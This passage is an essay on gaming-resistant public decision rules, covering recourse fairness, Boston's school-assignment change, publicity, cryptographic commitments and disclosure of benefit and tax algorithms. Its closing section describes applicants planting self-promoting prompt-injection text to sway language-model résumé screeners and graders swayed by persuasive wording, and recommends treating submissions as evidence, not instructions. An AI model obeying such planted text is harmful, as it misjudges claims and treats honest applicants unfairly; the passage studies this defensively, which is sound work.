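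Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, train the model without using group membership. They retrain it repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the deserving people who would have to change the most to pass. In one test on American income data, this reduced the burden on the worst-off racial group, measured by how far people had to change their features, from 4.56 to 3.01. The model also accepted at least 52% of deserving people in every group without their having to change anything, up from 27%, and its overall accuracy did not fall.

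In the same test, the gap between the groups' burdens grew from 0.03 to 0.85, although every group was better off. The original model would have looked fairer if judged by the gap alone. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the burden on the worst-off group. They also found that putting too much weight on that group could make the model less accurate.

Recent research also examines fairness between individuals. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, note that two people with nearly identical finances may face different costs because they belong to different groups. If the benefit agency used thresholds of 60 and 70 for its two groups, an applicant at 65 would pass without spending anything in one group but have to spend 0.25 in the other. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that any fixed threshold, even one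 shared by both groups, violates the principle of treating similar people similarly, since an applicant just above the line gets everything and one just below it gets nothing.

### Losing information about honest people

A decision-maker can also resist gaming by giving less weight to features that people can easily change, or by ignoring them. Complying with such a rule may be no burden to applicants, but the rule discards information about people who would have reported those features honestly.

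A disability agency might accept both medical tests and claimants' own accounts of their pain. Claimants can exaggerate pain far more easily than they can fake a scan. But if 20 of every 100 deserving claimants have a condition that no test detects, an agency that ignores claimants' accounts will wrongly refuse all 20. Ignoring the accounts reduces the total number of mistakes only if it stops more than 20 undeserving claimants who would have got through by exaggerating.

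Giving a feature less weight spreads the loss more widely. In the example based on Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight was about 0.59. A person whose natural score is ten points above average, and who games as much as the average person, would therefore be treated as only about six points above average. The rule gives too little to people with great need and too much to people with little need.

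The loss in accuracy may be small if the feature was not very informative. In the Kenyan experiment, the robust rule was about as accurate as the standard one when both were secret, but neither predicted well.

Social burden is not a reliable measure of this loss, since one can fall while the other rises. A university that stops asking for standardised test scores can save applicants hundreds of dollars, but it then knows less about them. Milli and colleagues, who give this example, consider the change worthwhile if the scores improve admissions only slightly.

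### Weak rules have victims too

Defenders of strict rules can reply that gaming also hurts deserving people when money or places are limited. In the benefit example, suppose the agency has enough money for full awards to half of its applicants, the share who deserve them, and divides it equally among everyone who passes. With a threshold of 50, awards are smaller and gaming is less attractive, so applicants add at most about 15 points instead of 20. About 65% of applicants pass, and each receives about 77% of a full award.

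Deserving applicants therefore lose about 0.23 each, slightly more than the average of 0.20 they would spend with a threshold of 70. The neediest also lose money under the weak rule. A person with a true score of 90 loses 0.23, compared with nothing under the strict rule.

But the strict rule is worse for a small minority who must spend twice as much to gain each point. Among the deserving members of this minority, a fifth lose the whole award and another fifth spend an average of half its value, so the average loss is 0.30 of the award's value. The objection is right that a weak rule can do more harm overall, but a strict rule can still be worse for the people who find it hardest to respond.

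If the budget is not fixed, paying the wrong people takes nothing directly from deserving claimants, and the case for a strict rule depends more on how much the public minds those payments.

### What an agency would have to measure

An agency could compare these harms by expressing both in awards. For every 1,000 applicants with ordinary costs, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 prevents 100 wrong payments and costs deserving applicants the equivalent of 25 awards. Raising it from 60 to 70 prevents another 100 wrong payments but costs deserving applicants another 75 awards. An agency that values preventing a wrong payment at half an award should stop at 60, while one that values it at a whole award should go to 70. For applicants with double costs, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 prevents no wrong payments and adds 100 wrong refusals.

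To make this calculation with real claimants, the agency would need independent inspectors to establish who deserves the award, as in a trial of disclosure. The inspectors could also record how much each person spent on fees, travel and advice, and how much time they spent, so that the agency could compare the burden on different groups.

The agency should also measure how much accuracy it loses by ignoring a feature. It could ask about that feature in a survey that has no effect on benefits, so people have less reason to exaggerate, and see how much the answers improve predictions of the inspectors' findings. To estimate the harm from wrong payments, it would need to know whether the money would otherwise have gone to other claimants.

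People who never apply are the hardest to count. Milli and colleagues note that a qualified person may not apply because of what they would have to do to be accepted. The agency has no record of these people, so the inspectors would have to look for them in the general population. Otherwise, a rule so demanding that deserving people stopped applying could appear to impose very little burden.

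## Whether a gaming-robust rule still serves citizens

The benefit agency could fairly call its threshold of 70 robust, even though some deserving people had to exaggerate their need to pass. Whether the rule serves the people it governs depends on the definition of "serves".

Aligning a public algorithm with citizens could mean at least four things. The rule should give people what the law entitles them to. It should leave people as well off as possible once they have responded to it. The people it governs should be able to accept it knowing how it works. They should also be able to contest its decisions and change the rule.

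A rule can withstand gaming and still fail any of these tests. Suppose the law entitles every household that cannot afford to heat its home to a £200 grant from the city. The city could pay everyone who lives in a building built before 1940. Nobody can change a building's age, so if old buildings are the coldest, the money will still go to cold homes after everyone knows the rule. But the city will pay rich families in old houses and refuse poor ones in new flats, which is not what the law requires.

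The city could instead require households to pay £150 for an inspection that only eligible ones would pass. Every decision would then be right, but each eligible family would keep only £50 of its £200. Or the city might predict need better by using applicants' country of birth. Nobody can change that either, but residents who learned the city was using it would have good reason to object.

A city could avoid all these faults and still give a family no way to correct a wrong income figure in its file. Voters might also have no way to change the rule until a ten-year contract with a software company ran out.

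### School places in Boston

In Boston, a robust rule protected parents from other parents' gaming more than it protected the school department. Until 2005, parents ranked up to five schools, and the school department assigned the places. Pupils with a sibling at a school had priority over most others, and for half of the places so did pupils who lived within walking distance. A lottery broke ties.

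Each school first gave places, in order of priority, to the pupils who had listed it first. Any places left over went to pupils who had listed it second, then third, and so on. Every place was final, so a pupil who listed a popular school first and didn't get in could find their second choice already full.

Suppose Ava, Ben and Cara all like Park School best, then Lake, then Hill, and each school has one place. Cara has the highest priority at Park, and Ben has the highest at Lake. Ben and Cara list the schools honestly. Ava's parents realise that Cara will get Park, so they list Lake first. Park then admits Cara, and Lake admits Ava, the only pupil who listed it first. By the time Lake considers second choices, it has no place left for Ben, who ends up at Hill.

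In 2005 Boston switched to a method called deferred acceptance. Each pupil applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice. That school compares them with the pupils it already holds, and may drop someone to make room. Places become final only when no school turns anyone away.

If Ava's parents tried the same trick, Lake would hold her in the first round while Park held Cara and turned Ben away. Ben would then apply to Lake, which would drop Ava because he has priority. She would end up at Hill, just as she would with an honest list.

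| Pupil | Old system, all honest | Old system, Ava lists Lake first | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Hill | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | Lake | Hill | Lake |
| Cara | Park | Park | Park |

Economists call a method strategy-proof if nobody can do better by misreporting what they want. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the pupils.

In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues describe making the case for the change to school officials, who at first doubted that parents misreported their choices. They asked the officials which elementary school was the most popular, and were told it was the Lyndon. They then asked whether every nearby family listed it first. The officials said of course not, because you can't get into the Lyndon without priority.

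The Lyndon school had 50 places. In 2001–02, 151 pupils listed it first and only 45 listed it second. Those 45 wasted a choice, because the school filled up with pupils who had listed it first. A parents' group in the west of the city warned its members against this mistake, but many other families made it. Of the 15,135 pupils in the study, 2,910 listed two oversubscribed schools first and second, and 782 of these got none of the schools on their lists. Just leaving out the second school would have got 63 of those 782 a place at another school they had listed.

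That number is small, but it counts only one kind of mistake. Nobody could count the rest, because the records showed what parents had written, not what they wanted. The city's own measure of success was unreliable for the same reason. About 78% of elementary pupils got their first-listed school, but some parents had listed a school first because they expected their child to get in.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, model school choice when some families always list schools honestly and others respond strategically. In the model, honest pupils in effect lose their priority to strategic ones, except at their first-choice schools. The strategic pupils do at least as well as they would under deferred acceptance, provided they settle on the outcome that suits them best. Boston's superintendent made much the same point when he recommended a strategy-proof method, saying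 it "levels the playing field".

This is a better kind of robustness than the agency's threshold of 70. Parents who list schools honestly lose nothing by it, whereas the threshold can deny an honest claimant an award she deserves. Parents can also spend their time visiting schools instead of finding out how many siblings will take up places that year.

A benefit agency cannot simply copy Boston's method. Only a family knows which school it prefers, and deferred acceptance gives it no reason to hide that. But nearly every applicant for a benefit wants the award, however great or small their need. Boston's method also protects only against false preferences. A family can still use a friend's address to get priority, or buy a home next to the school.

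### What honest lists leave out

One of the economists who had advised Boston later helped make a case for the old system. In *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009) point out that an honest list shows which school a family prefers but not how strongly. In their example, three pupils rank three schools in the same order, each school has one place, and no pupil has priority at any school.

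| Pupil | Value of best school | Value of middle school | Value of worst school |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Deferred acceptance can only assign the three pupils by lottery, so each has a one-third chance of each school, which is worth 0.33 on average. Under the old system, the third pupil would do best to misreport a preference and list the middle school first, which guarantees a place there, worth 0.4. The other two would then have an even chance of the best school or the worst, also worth 0.4 on average, so the misreport leaves all three better off.

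Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda prove that this holds whenever all pupils rank the schools in the same order, no school has priorities, and pupils with the same tastes behave alike. Any pupil could copy the mix of lists that the whole population submits and have the same chance of each school as under deferred acceptance, so any list they choose instead must be at least as good for them.

Even honest families can gain, because strategic families avoid the most popular schools, which improves everyone else's odds. In a version with two pupils of each type, one honest and one strategic, the honest pupils with the first two pupils' tastes get 0.36 on average. The honest pupil with the third pupil's tastes gets 0.32, slightly less than under deferred acceptance.

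Pathak and Sönmez found a worse result for honest families, but they assumed that schools rank all pupils strictly and that strategic families know exactly whom they are competing with. Boston's schools gave many pupils the same priority and used a lottery to separate them. Families there also seem to want similar schools. In 2007–08, only 8 of 26 schools had more first-choice applicants than places for ninth-graders, whereas about 22 would have if families' preferences had been unrelated. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large markets with broad priority groups like Boston's. They proved that either system can be the better one for many honest pupils and for many strategic ones.

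It is therefore uncertain whether the change made Boston's families better off on average. The fairness argument for it is stronger. Under deferred acceptance, no pupil loses a place to someone with lower priority, as Ben did under the old rule, and officials can give every parent the same advice. At a 2005 hearing, one parent described having to tell others, "don't make your first choice your first choice."

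Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda want school districts to weigh the welfare lost through strategy-proofness before they switch, but they do not ask Boston to return to its old system. By the time they wrote, Seattle had returned to a version of that system.

### Accuracy and welfare

Economists who study school choice start from what families want, whereas computer scientists who study strategic classification have mostly started from the institution's goal of making few mistakes. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) criticise the field for treating people's responses mainly as an obstacle to accuracy. They argue that accuracy should be a means of making people better off.

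They define welfare as the average of *w* × *u* over everyone affected, where *u* is how much a person benefits and *w* is how much weight society gives to that benefit. Maximising accuracy is a special case that gives everyone the same weight and assumes each person gets a benefit of 1 from a correct decision and 0 from a wrong one. This is a strange assumption for welfare payments, since a claimant gains nothing when the agency correctly refuses her.

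Suppose one rule wrongly refuses an award to 8 people in severe need, and the award is worth £5,000 to each of them. Another rule wrongly refuses it to 12 people in mild need, and it is worth £1,000 to each of them. The first rule is more accurate, but its mistakes cost people £40,000 in total, compared with £12,000 for the second.

Rosenfeld and Xu use the example of a school that offers extra help to pupils who need to pass an exam to graduate. The school trains a model to predict which pupils will benefit from the help. Even an accurate model does not account for how much passing would matter to each pupil, or whether the selected pupils will take part. Because places are limited, pupils also compete for them, which favours those best at looking suitable. Much work on strategic classification leaves out this competition, although many of its examples concern loans, jobs and college places.

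A welfare objective has its own difficulties, several of which Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge. Someone has to compare one person's gain with another's and choose the weights, a task they would leave to a "social planner", such as a government. The planner also needs to know how much each person would benefit, and people who want the award have a reason to overstate that. An agency that switched from accuracy to welfare would therefore face a new kind of gaming.

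### Claimants and taxpayers

Citizens pay for benefits as well as claim them, often at different times in their lives. The table compares three published rules from the benefit example: the two thresholds, and the lottery that gives people with scores between 40 and 60 a chance of an award that rises with their score.

| Rule | Awards paid per 100 applicants | Wrong decisions | Cost of gaming, in awards |
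|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Threshold of 70 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Lottery from 40 to 60 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

If one adult in ten applies each year for an award of £1,000, the threshold of 50 costs the average adult £70 a year in tax, and the other two rules cost £50 each. Taxpayers who care only about the bill will therefore be happy with either the threshold of 70 or the lottery. Claimants who are entitled to the award but score below 60 may be less happy with the lottery, because they could lose the draw.

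Gaming wastes the same amount under both thresholds. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 saves taxpayers 20 awards but takes them from people who benefited from them. If a pound is worth the same to everyone, the payments cancel out and only the cost of gaming matters, so the lottery is best and the two thresholds tie. If an award does claimants more than twice as much good as the same money would do taxpayers, the threshold of 50 is best, even though a fifth of its decisions are wrong.

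The legal question is simpler, because only the threshold of 70 pays everyone who is entitled and nobody else. An official who chose one of the other rules on welfare grounds would be overriding a decision that belongs to the legislature. Legislators can change the law if they think people with scores of 30 need the money. An agency can still pursue welfare within the law, for example by making it easier for entitled people to prove their need.

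### Rules that only work in secret

The publicity requirement holds that a rule or principle must be fit for people to know about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Immanuel Kant's famous 1795 version says that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity, meaning that the principle would defeat its own purpose if people knew about it. On the encyclopedia's reading, the test concerns how an ideal, rational public would judge the principle, so it does not always require actual disclosure. A principle can also pass the test and still be unjust, because a ruler with enough power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

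Whether a secret audit formula passes a publicity test depends on how specifically it is described. If the police announce the date of a raid on a gang, they will find nobody there, but that does not make the raid unjust. They can still tell the public that they sometimes make surprise raids. A tax authority can also admit that it uses a secret formula and explain why, without revealing the formula.

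This makes the test easy to pass, because officials can defend almost any secret if they describe it in general enough terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a suggestion by the philosopher David Luban that makes the test more useful. If publicity would defeat a principle, that is a sign of injustice only when it would do so at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. Suppose one fraud score flags claims that share a bank account, and another counts foreign birth against applicants. Publishing the first would help fraudsters, who could open more accounts, while publishing the second would lead to justified objections.

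John Rawls set a stricter standard than Kant did. He wanted principles of justice that do not depend on citizens' ignorance, that tell people clearly what to do, and that let them see whether others are complying. He was writing about the principles behind a society's main institutions, not scoring formulas, but an award's hidden threshold does not meet his standard if it would fail once claimants knew it.

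The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice can require things nobody can measure exactly. A husband should do his fair share of the housework, for instance, even if nobody can tell how bad his backache is. One reply is that clear public standards matter most when a rule places a large burden on people relative to the good it does. Losing a disability award is a large burden for the claimant, so this reply supports publishing the rule that decides who gets one.

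Fuller (1964), in *The Morality of Law*, arrived at the requirement that laws be public by asking what makes something a law at all. He imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarises these failures, which include not publishing the rules people have to follow, changing them too often for anyone to rely on them, and announcing one rule but applying another.

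Several defences against gaming come close to Rex's mistakes. An agency that hides its threshold is not publishing its rule, and one that retrains its model every month may change the rule too often. The threshold of 70 has a subtler problem. If the law entitles everyone whose need is 50 or more, an honest applicant at 60 has a right to the award, but the agency will refuse her. Publishing the threshold lets her foresee the refusal, but the agency's decision still departs from the law.

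Fuller's demand for publication concerns rules that people have to follow, so it does not obviously cover a formula for choosing which tax returns to audit. An authority could keep such a formula secret and still meet a reasonable publicity requirement if it publishes its policy of secrecy and lets an independent reviewer check that the formula contains nothing people would rightly object to.

### Where the tests conflict

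A secret rule can do well on entitlement and welfare, as the hidden threshold of 50 did when nobody could guess it, but it works only because claimants do not know it. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick was willing to accept this kind of arrangement. He thought secrecy could sometimes make an action right that would otherwise be wrong, and that this idea should itself stay fairly secret. Rosenfeld and Xu do not go nearly as far, but they too treat transparency as something that may or may not make people better off.

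Rawls, by contrast, doubted that welfare could serve as a public standard, partly because nobody can measure it accurately. A claimant can check whether her score is above a published threshold, but not whether the agency has maximised the welfare of everyone in the country. Philosophers still disagree about how much this matters. *Publicity in morality* (2010), for example, defends the publicity requirement against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer.

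Robustness can also conflict with people's power to change a rule. Frankel and Kartik's reduced weights, like the lottery, work only if officials stick to them. Legislators could address this by committing to the rule for several years and then reviewing it in public. Claimants could still appeal individual decisions during that time, since correcting one person's file does not change the rule.

Boston's case shows that people can change a rule they understand. A newspaper described the old system's faults in 2003, and the school committee voted after two years of analysis and discussion. A community task force had at first recommended a different strategy-proof method, which would have let families trade priorities. The superintendent preferred deferred acceptance, partly because he was uneasy about families trading a priority they had only because of a sibling.

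Public hearings do not reach everyone equally, though. The leader of the west Boston parents' group, whose members knew how to use the old system, spoke against changing it and asked for more help for parents making their choices. A family like Ben's might not have known that they had lost a place because of the system, so they would have had little reason to attend.

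## How much an AI that decides for the public should disclose

Boston could publish every detail of its school-assignment rule, deferred acceptance, because no parent could use the details to gain an advantage over another. Few public rules are that safe to publish, so most authorities have to decide piece by piece what to disclose. They can test each piece against Cofone and Strandburg's four conditions for harmful gaming: the proxy is only loosely tied to what it is meant to measure, people can change the features it relies on, the changes are worth the total effort and expense, and they improve a person's result without making that person more entitled to it.

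If any condition fails, fear of gaming is not a good reason to withhold that information. Suppose an employer prefers tall people for a job restocking shelves. An applicant who is five foot one cannot make herself taller after learning this, but she can argue that she would be quicker at the lower shelves. If police look out for plane tickets bought with cash at the last minute, drug smugglers could book two weeks ahead by card, but that leaves a record and may not suit the way they work, so the change may hurt them more than it helps. A borrower who starts paying on time because lenders reward it has become a better borrower.

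An authority can sometimes keep a condition from being met by choosing a better proxy. In another of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a software company screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, which anyone can buy. If it used grades in software engineering courses instead, it could check them with the university. It could then publish the rule, which might attract better-trained applicants.

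The test can show that an argument for secrecy fails, but meeting all four conditions is not enough to justify secrecy, because the public may still gain more from disclosure than it loses to gaming.

### What to disclose, and to whom

| Information | What people can do with it | Risk of gaming if public |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Challenge the aim | Very low |
| Data sources | Find errors in their own records | Low, unless they reveal what the authority never checks |
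| Error rates | Judge whether the rule works | Very low |
| List of features | Supply the right evidence, or guess what to change | Low for features that people cannot change or that others verify |
| Weights | Find the easiest change that helps | High for features that people can easily change |
| Threshold | Decide how far to go | High if people can work out their own score |
| Code | All of the above | As high as for the riskiest detail it contains |

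Disclosing the changeable features, their weights and the threshold together is riskiest, because people can then calculate their best response. Each is less useful to them alone. For example, someone who knows that a score of 50 earns an award cannot work out how to reach it without knowing how the agency calculates the score. But Shao and colleagues note that people may still try, so an authority should check whether a partial disclosure leads deserving applicants to guess badly.

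Full disclosure can be safe when the features an AI relies on are hard to fake. According to Cofone and Strandburg, Canadian banks have used open criteria to assess mortgage risk since 2008, and people do not game these criteria because they cover factors such as income, employment and savings.

The risk also depends on who receives the information. A letter explaining one claimant's score reveals little about the rule, but an adviser who collects hundreds of letters may be able to reconstruct it. An auditor can see the weights and code without helping anyone game the rule, as long as nothing leaks. A court can allow only the lawyers and experts in a case to see the material, or a judge can examine it alone.

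Cofone and Strandburg describe differentiated disclosure, in which the authority, or the law that governs it, determines separately what to disclose, when, to whom and on what legal basis. The public might get the error rates and data sources at once, and more detail later if these reveal a problem. Qualified researchers might get access only for certain kinds of test. A union or a claimants' organisation could examine the rule on its members' behalf, perhaps with a legal duty of loyalty to them.

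These arrangements have weaknesses. An auditor may need to understand both data science and disability, and few people understand both. General descriptions can also sound more informative than they are. For example, an agency can say its model meets a standard of fairness without disclosing whether the training data favoured one group.

### What people say they want to know

BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports on a study for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. Over several weeks, 32 people learned about public algorithms and helped design the information that should accompany them. They discussed examples from parking, recruitment and policing.

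Most participants knew almost nothing about public algorithms at the start. They came to think that all the information should be available somewhere, but expected to look at it only if something went wrong. They also expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them.

Participants most wanted to know what the algorithm did, why the authority used it, and how to ask a question or find out more. For decisions with serious consequences, they wanted the authority to tell people this up front. They ranked technical details last, so the information they most wanted is among the safest to disclose.

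The participants were varied but not representative, and the study took place before language models came into wide use. People who have just lost a benefit might care much more about the weights than volunteers discussing parking cameras did.

### Holding a secret rule to account

An authority that keeps part of its rule secret can still prove that it has not changed it. It does this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The authority puts the rule in a file *m*, picks a secret random number *r*, and uses a standard public method to calculate

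*c* = Commit(*m*; *r*).

It then publishes *c*, a short string of characters. A good commitment is hiding, meaning *c* reveals nothing about the rule, and binding, meaning the authority cannot feasibly find a different rule that produces the same *c*. If a court later orders the authority to hand over *m* and *r*, the court can repeat the calculation and confirm that this was the rule in force on the day the authority published *c*.

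The random number *r* is essential. If the authority left it out and the file contained only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, anyone could find the threshold by calculating *c* for all 101 possible values and seeing which one matched.

A commitment does not show that the authority followed the rule, but the authority can prove this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. He holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still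 does not know which ball is red.

An authority can prove to a claimant that it used the same rule for her as for everyone else without revealing the rule. It publishes cryptographic commitments to the rule, her data and the decision, then proves that the rule applied to those data gives that decision. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that proves to each customer that it is still using the model an auditor approved.

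Researchers have designed such systems for several kinds of secret decision. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes one that lets a lender prove that its credit scores came from an approved model. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes one that lets a bank prove to its supervisor that a model meets a list of regulatory controls. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies these tools to secret surveillance orders, so that courts can publish overall statistics without alerting suspects. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that officials cannot backdate.

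None of this shows that a rule is lawful or sensible, or that a claimant's data are correct. Luck and colleagues also warn that a model certified on test cases its maker has already seen can still perform badly on new ones. A confidential auditor should therefore test the model on cases its maker has not seen and judge whether its features are acceptable. The commitment then lets the public confirm that the authority is using the rule the auditor examined.

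The authority can also publish a rule after it has stopped using it, but the old rule may reveal much of the new one. To estimate how much, an auditor could run both rules on the same 100,000 tax returns and have each select 1,000. Publishing the old rule would reveal most of the new one if 900 of the selected returns were the same, and much less if only 50 were.

### A disability benefit

Suppose an agency awards points for difficulty with walking, washing and cooking, and pays anyone with enough points. A model suggests how many points to award, based on the claim form and medical records.

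Claimants cannot easily change their hospital records, so publishing how many points a diagnosis earns carries little risk. Publishing how many points a walking distance earns is riskier, because claimants report the distance themselves. Their report meets all four conditions for gaming: it is a loose proxy for disability, they can easily change it, the award gives them a reason to, and reporting a shorter distance does not make them more disabled.

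Even so, the agency should publish the points for walking. The form asks about walking, so claimants already know that it matters, and secrecy hides only the exact cut-off. Honest claimants need that detail. A woman who can walk 50 metres once but then must rest for the day needs to know whether the rule counts a distance she cannot repeat. Otherwise, she may not mention her need to rest, which would qualify her.

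Suppose that, for every 1,000 claims, publication leads to 30 more wrong payments and prevents 20 wrong refusals. An agency that considers a wrong refusal twice as bad as a wrong payment should publish, because preventing 20 wrong refusals is worth as much to it as preventing 40 wrong payments, and publication adds only 30. It could reduce the number of added wrong payments by checking more answers against medical evidence.

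The agency should publish the criteria, points, threshold and error rates, and tell each claimant how many points she received and on what evidence. It should give an auditor the code and the model, and publish both except for any part that it can show would help people make false claims. It can keep secret how it detects forged documents and which claims it will check. The published threshold should be the one the law sets, with no margin added for expected exaggeration.

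### The choice of tax returns to audit

Suppose a tax authority gives more attention to returns with charitable deductions that are large relative to the taxpayer's income. If it published the exact level that triggers an audit, someone inventing donations could claim slightly less and evade tax without triggering one. All four conditions hold here too, but honest taxpayers lose much less from secrecy, since they can still obey the law and contest any bill that follows an audit.

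Some information about audits encourages honesty. If a tax authority announces that it compares wages on tax returns with employers' records, people have good reason to report their wages in full. They then pay the tax they owe on those wages, so they are really complying and the authority should publish the practice.

The tax authority should keep secret the weights, the cut-offs and any telltale features that taxpayers could easily disguise. It should publish its data sources, the features it refuses to use, the share of audits it chooses at random, and how often audits of different groups find nothing wrong. An independent auditor should see everything. The authority should also commit to its formula before people file their returns, and publish old formulas once an auditor confirms that they reveal little about the current one. Anyone the authority repeatedly audits and clears should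 be able to ask an independent reviewer to find out why.

The authority can also prove that its random audits are random. Before the filing deadline, it commits to a secret number. After the deadline, a public lottery draw supplies a second number, and a published method combines the two to select the returns to audit. The authority cannot influence the selection because it fixed its number before the draw, and taxpayers cannot predict it because they know neither number when they file.

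France's family benefits fund, Cnaf, has gone further by publishing on its website the source code of the model that has helped it choose which claims to check since January 2026. Digital rights campaigners say it had previously refused to disclose the code it was using. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a group suing the fund over its scoring, the fund argued in court five days after the release that the code of the disputed version should stay secret.

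The fund may be able to disclose more because it depends less on what claimants choose to report. Claimants of two major benefits must now report an income figure printed on their payslips (Cnaf, 2026), which makes the figure harder to misstate, whatever they learn from the code.

The release could also provide evidence about gaming. The fund says that 26% of the fraud it detects comes from checks targeted by this kind of model. If fraudsters use the code to avoid these checks, that share should fall. But the new model and the change in income reporting could also affect it, so the fund would need random checks to isolate the effect of gaming.

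Publishing the code has not ended the dispute. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) welcomes the release but says that a 2025 internal study acknowledged discriminatory effects. The fund's own ethics working group, in minutes published by Cnaf (2025), concluded that the fund must prove its models do not discriminate and recommended explaining them in terms claimants can understand.

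### When the decider is a language model

When a language model assesses claims, the rule it follows is partly written text, such as a scoring guide in plain English, and partly what it learned in training. Cofone and Strandburg extend their framework to such models and to AI agents. They propose that authorities report which way these systems' errors tend to go and how the errors differ between groups, much as for a scoring formula.

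Officials may not even disclose that they are using a model. In 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT and a list of keywords to help decide which humanities grants to cancel. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful, finding that the staff had no authority to make them and had used race, gender and other protected characteristics as criteria. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) says that the plaintiffs obtained details of the staff's role from depositions and records through the lawsuit. Fear of gaming could not have justified secrecy here, because the grants had already been awarded and nobody could rewrite an application.

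Claimants can game new applications by having AI assistants write them to suit a published scoring guide. The agency can avoid this by having the model extract facts, such as diagnoses and dates of treatment, and letting the claimant correct them. Officials would then check the facts against records and apply a fixed, published rule. Better writing would earn no points, so the agency could safely publish the guide.

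A published guide may also misdescribe what the model does. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that language models often gave flawed answers higher marks when the same content was worded more persuasively. Every model tested had this weakness. An agency should therefore publish test results as well as instructions. It could write 1,000 pairs of claims that state the same facts in different words. If the model made different recommendations for the two claims in 80 pairs, the public would learn that wording alone could change the result in 8% of these tests, but not which wording works.

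The agency would have to repeat the tests after every update, because a new version of the model may apply the same guide differently. The agency should disclose which version it uses and commit to the model, instructions and settings together. If it rents the model from a company, the company would have to make part of that commitment.

Zero-knowledge proofs are harder to use with large language models. *ZK-SR117* describes existing fairness proofs for models with tens of millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but leading language models have many times more. For now, an auditor could more easily rerun a sample of decisions on the same version of the model.

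Applicants may also plant text intended to influence the model. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested subtle self-promotion that added no qualifications. It reliably improved an applicant's ranking when few people used it and the résumés were of similar quality, but the advantage collapsed when many people used it. Hiding the scoring guide may do little to prevent this, since people can praise themselves without reading it.

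An agency should have its system treat applicants' submissions as evidence, never as instructions. It can also compare each recommendation with one based only on verified facts, and send the case to an official if the two differ greatly. It should tell applicants that it makes these checks but keep the detection methods secret, because people could use them to disguise text meant to influence the system. If the agency finds such text, an official should set it aside and assess the rest of the claim. The claimant may be disabled even if she tried to influence the system, and an adviser may have added the text without telling her.
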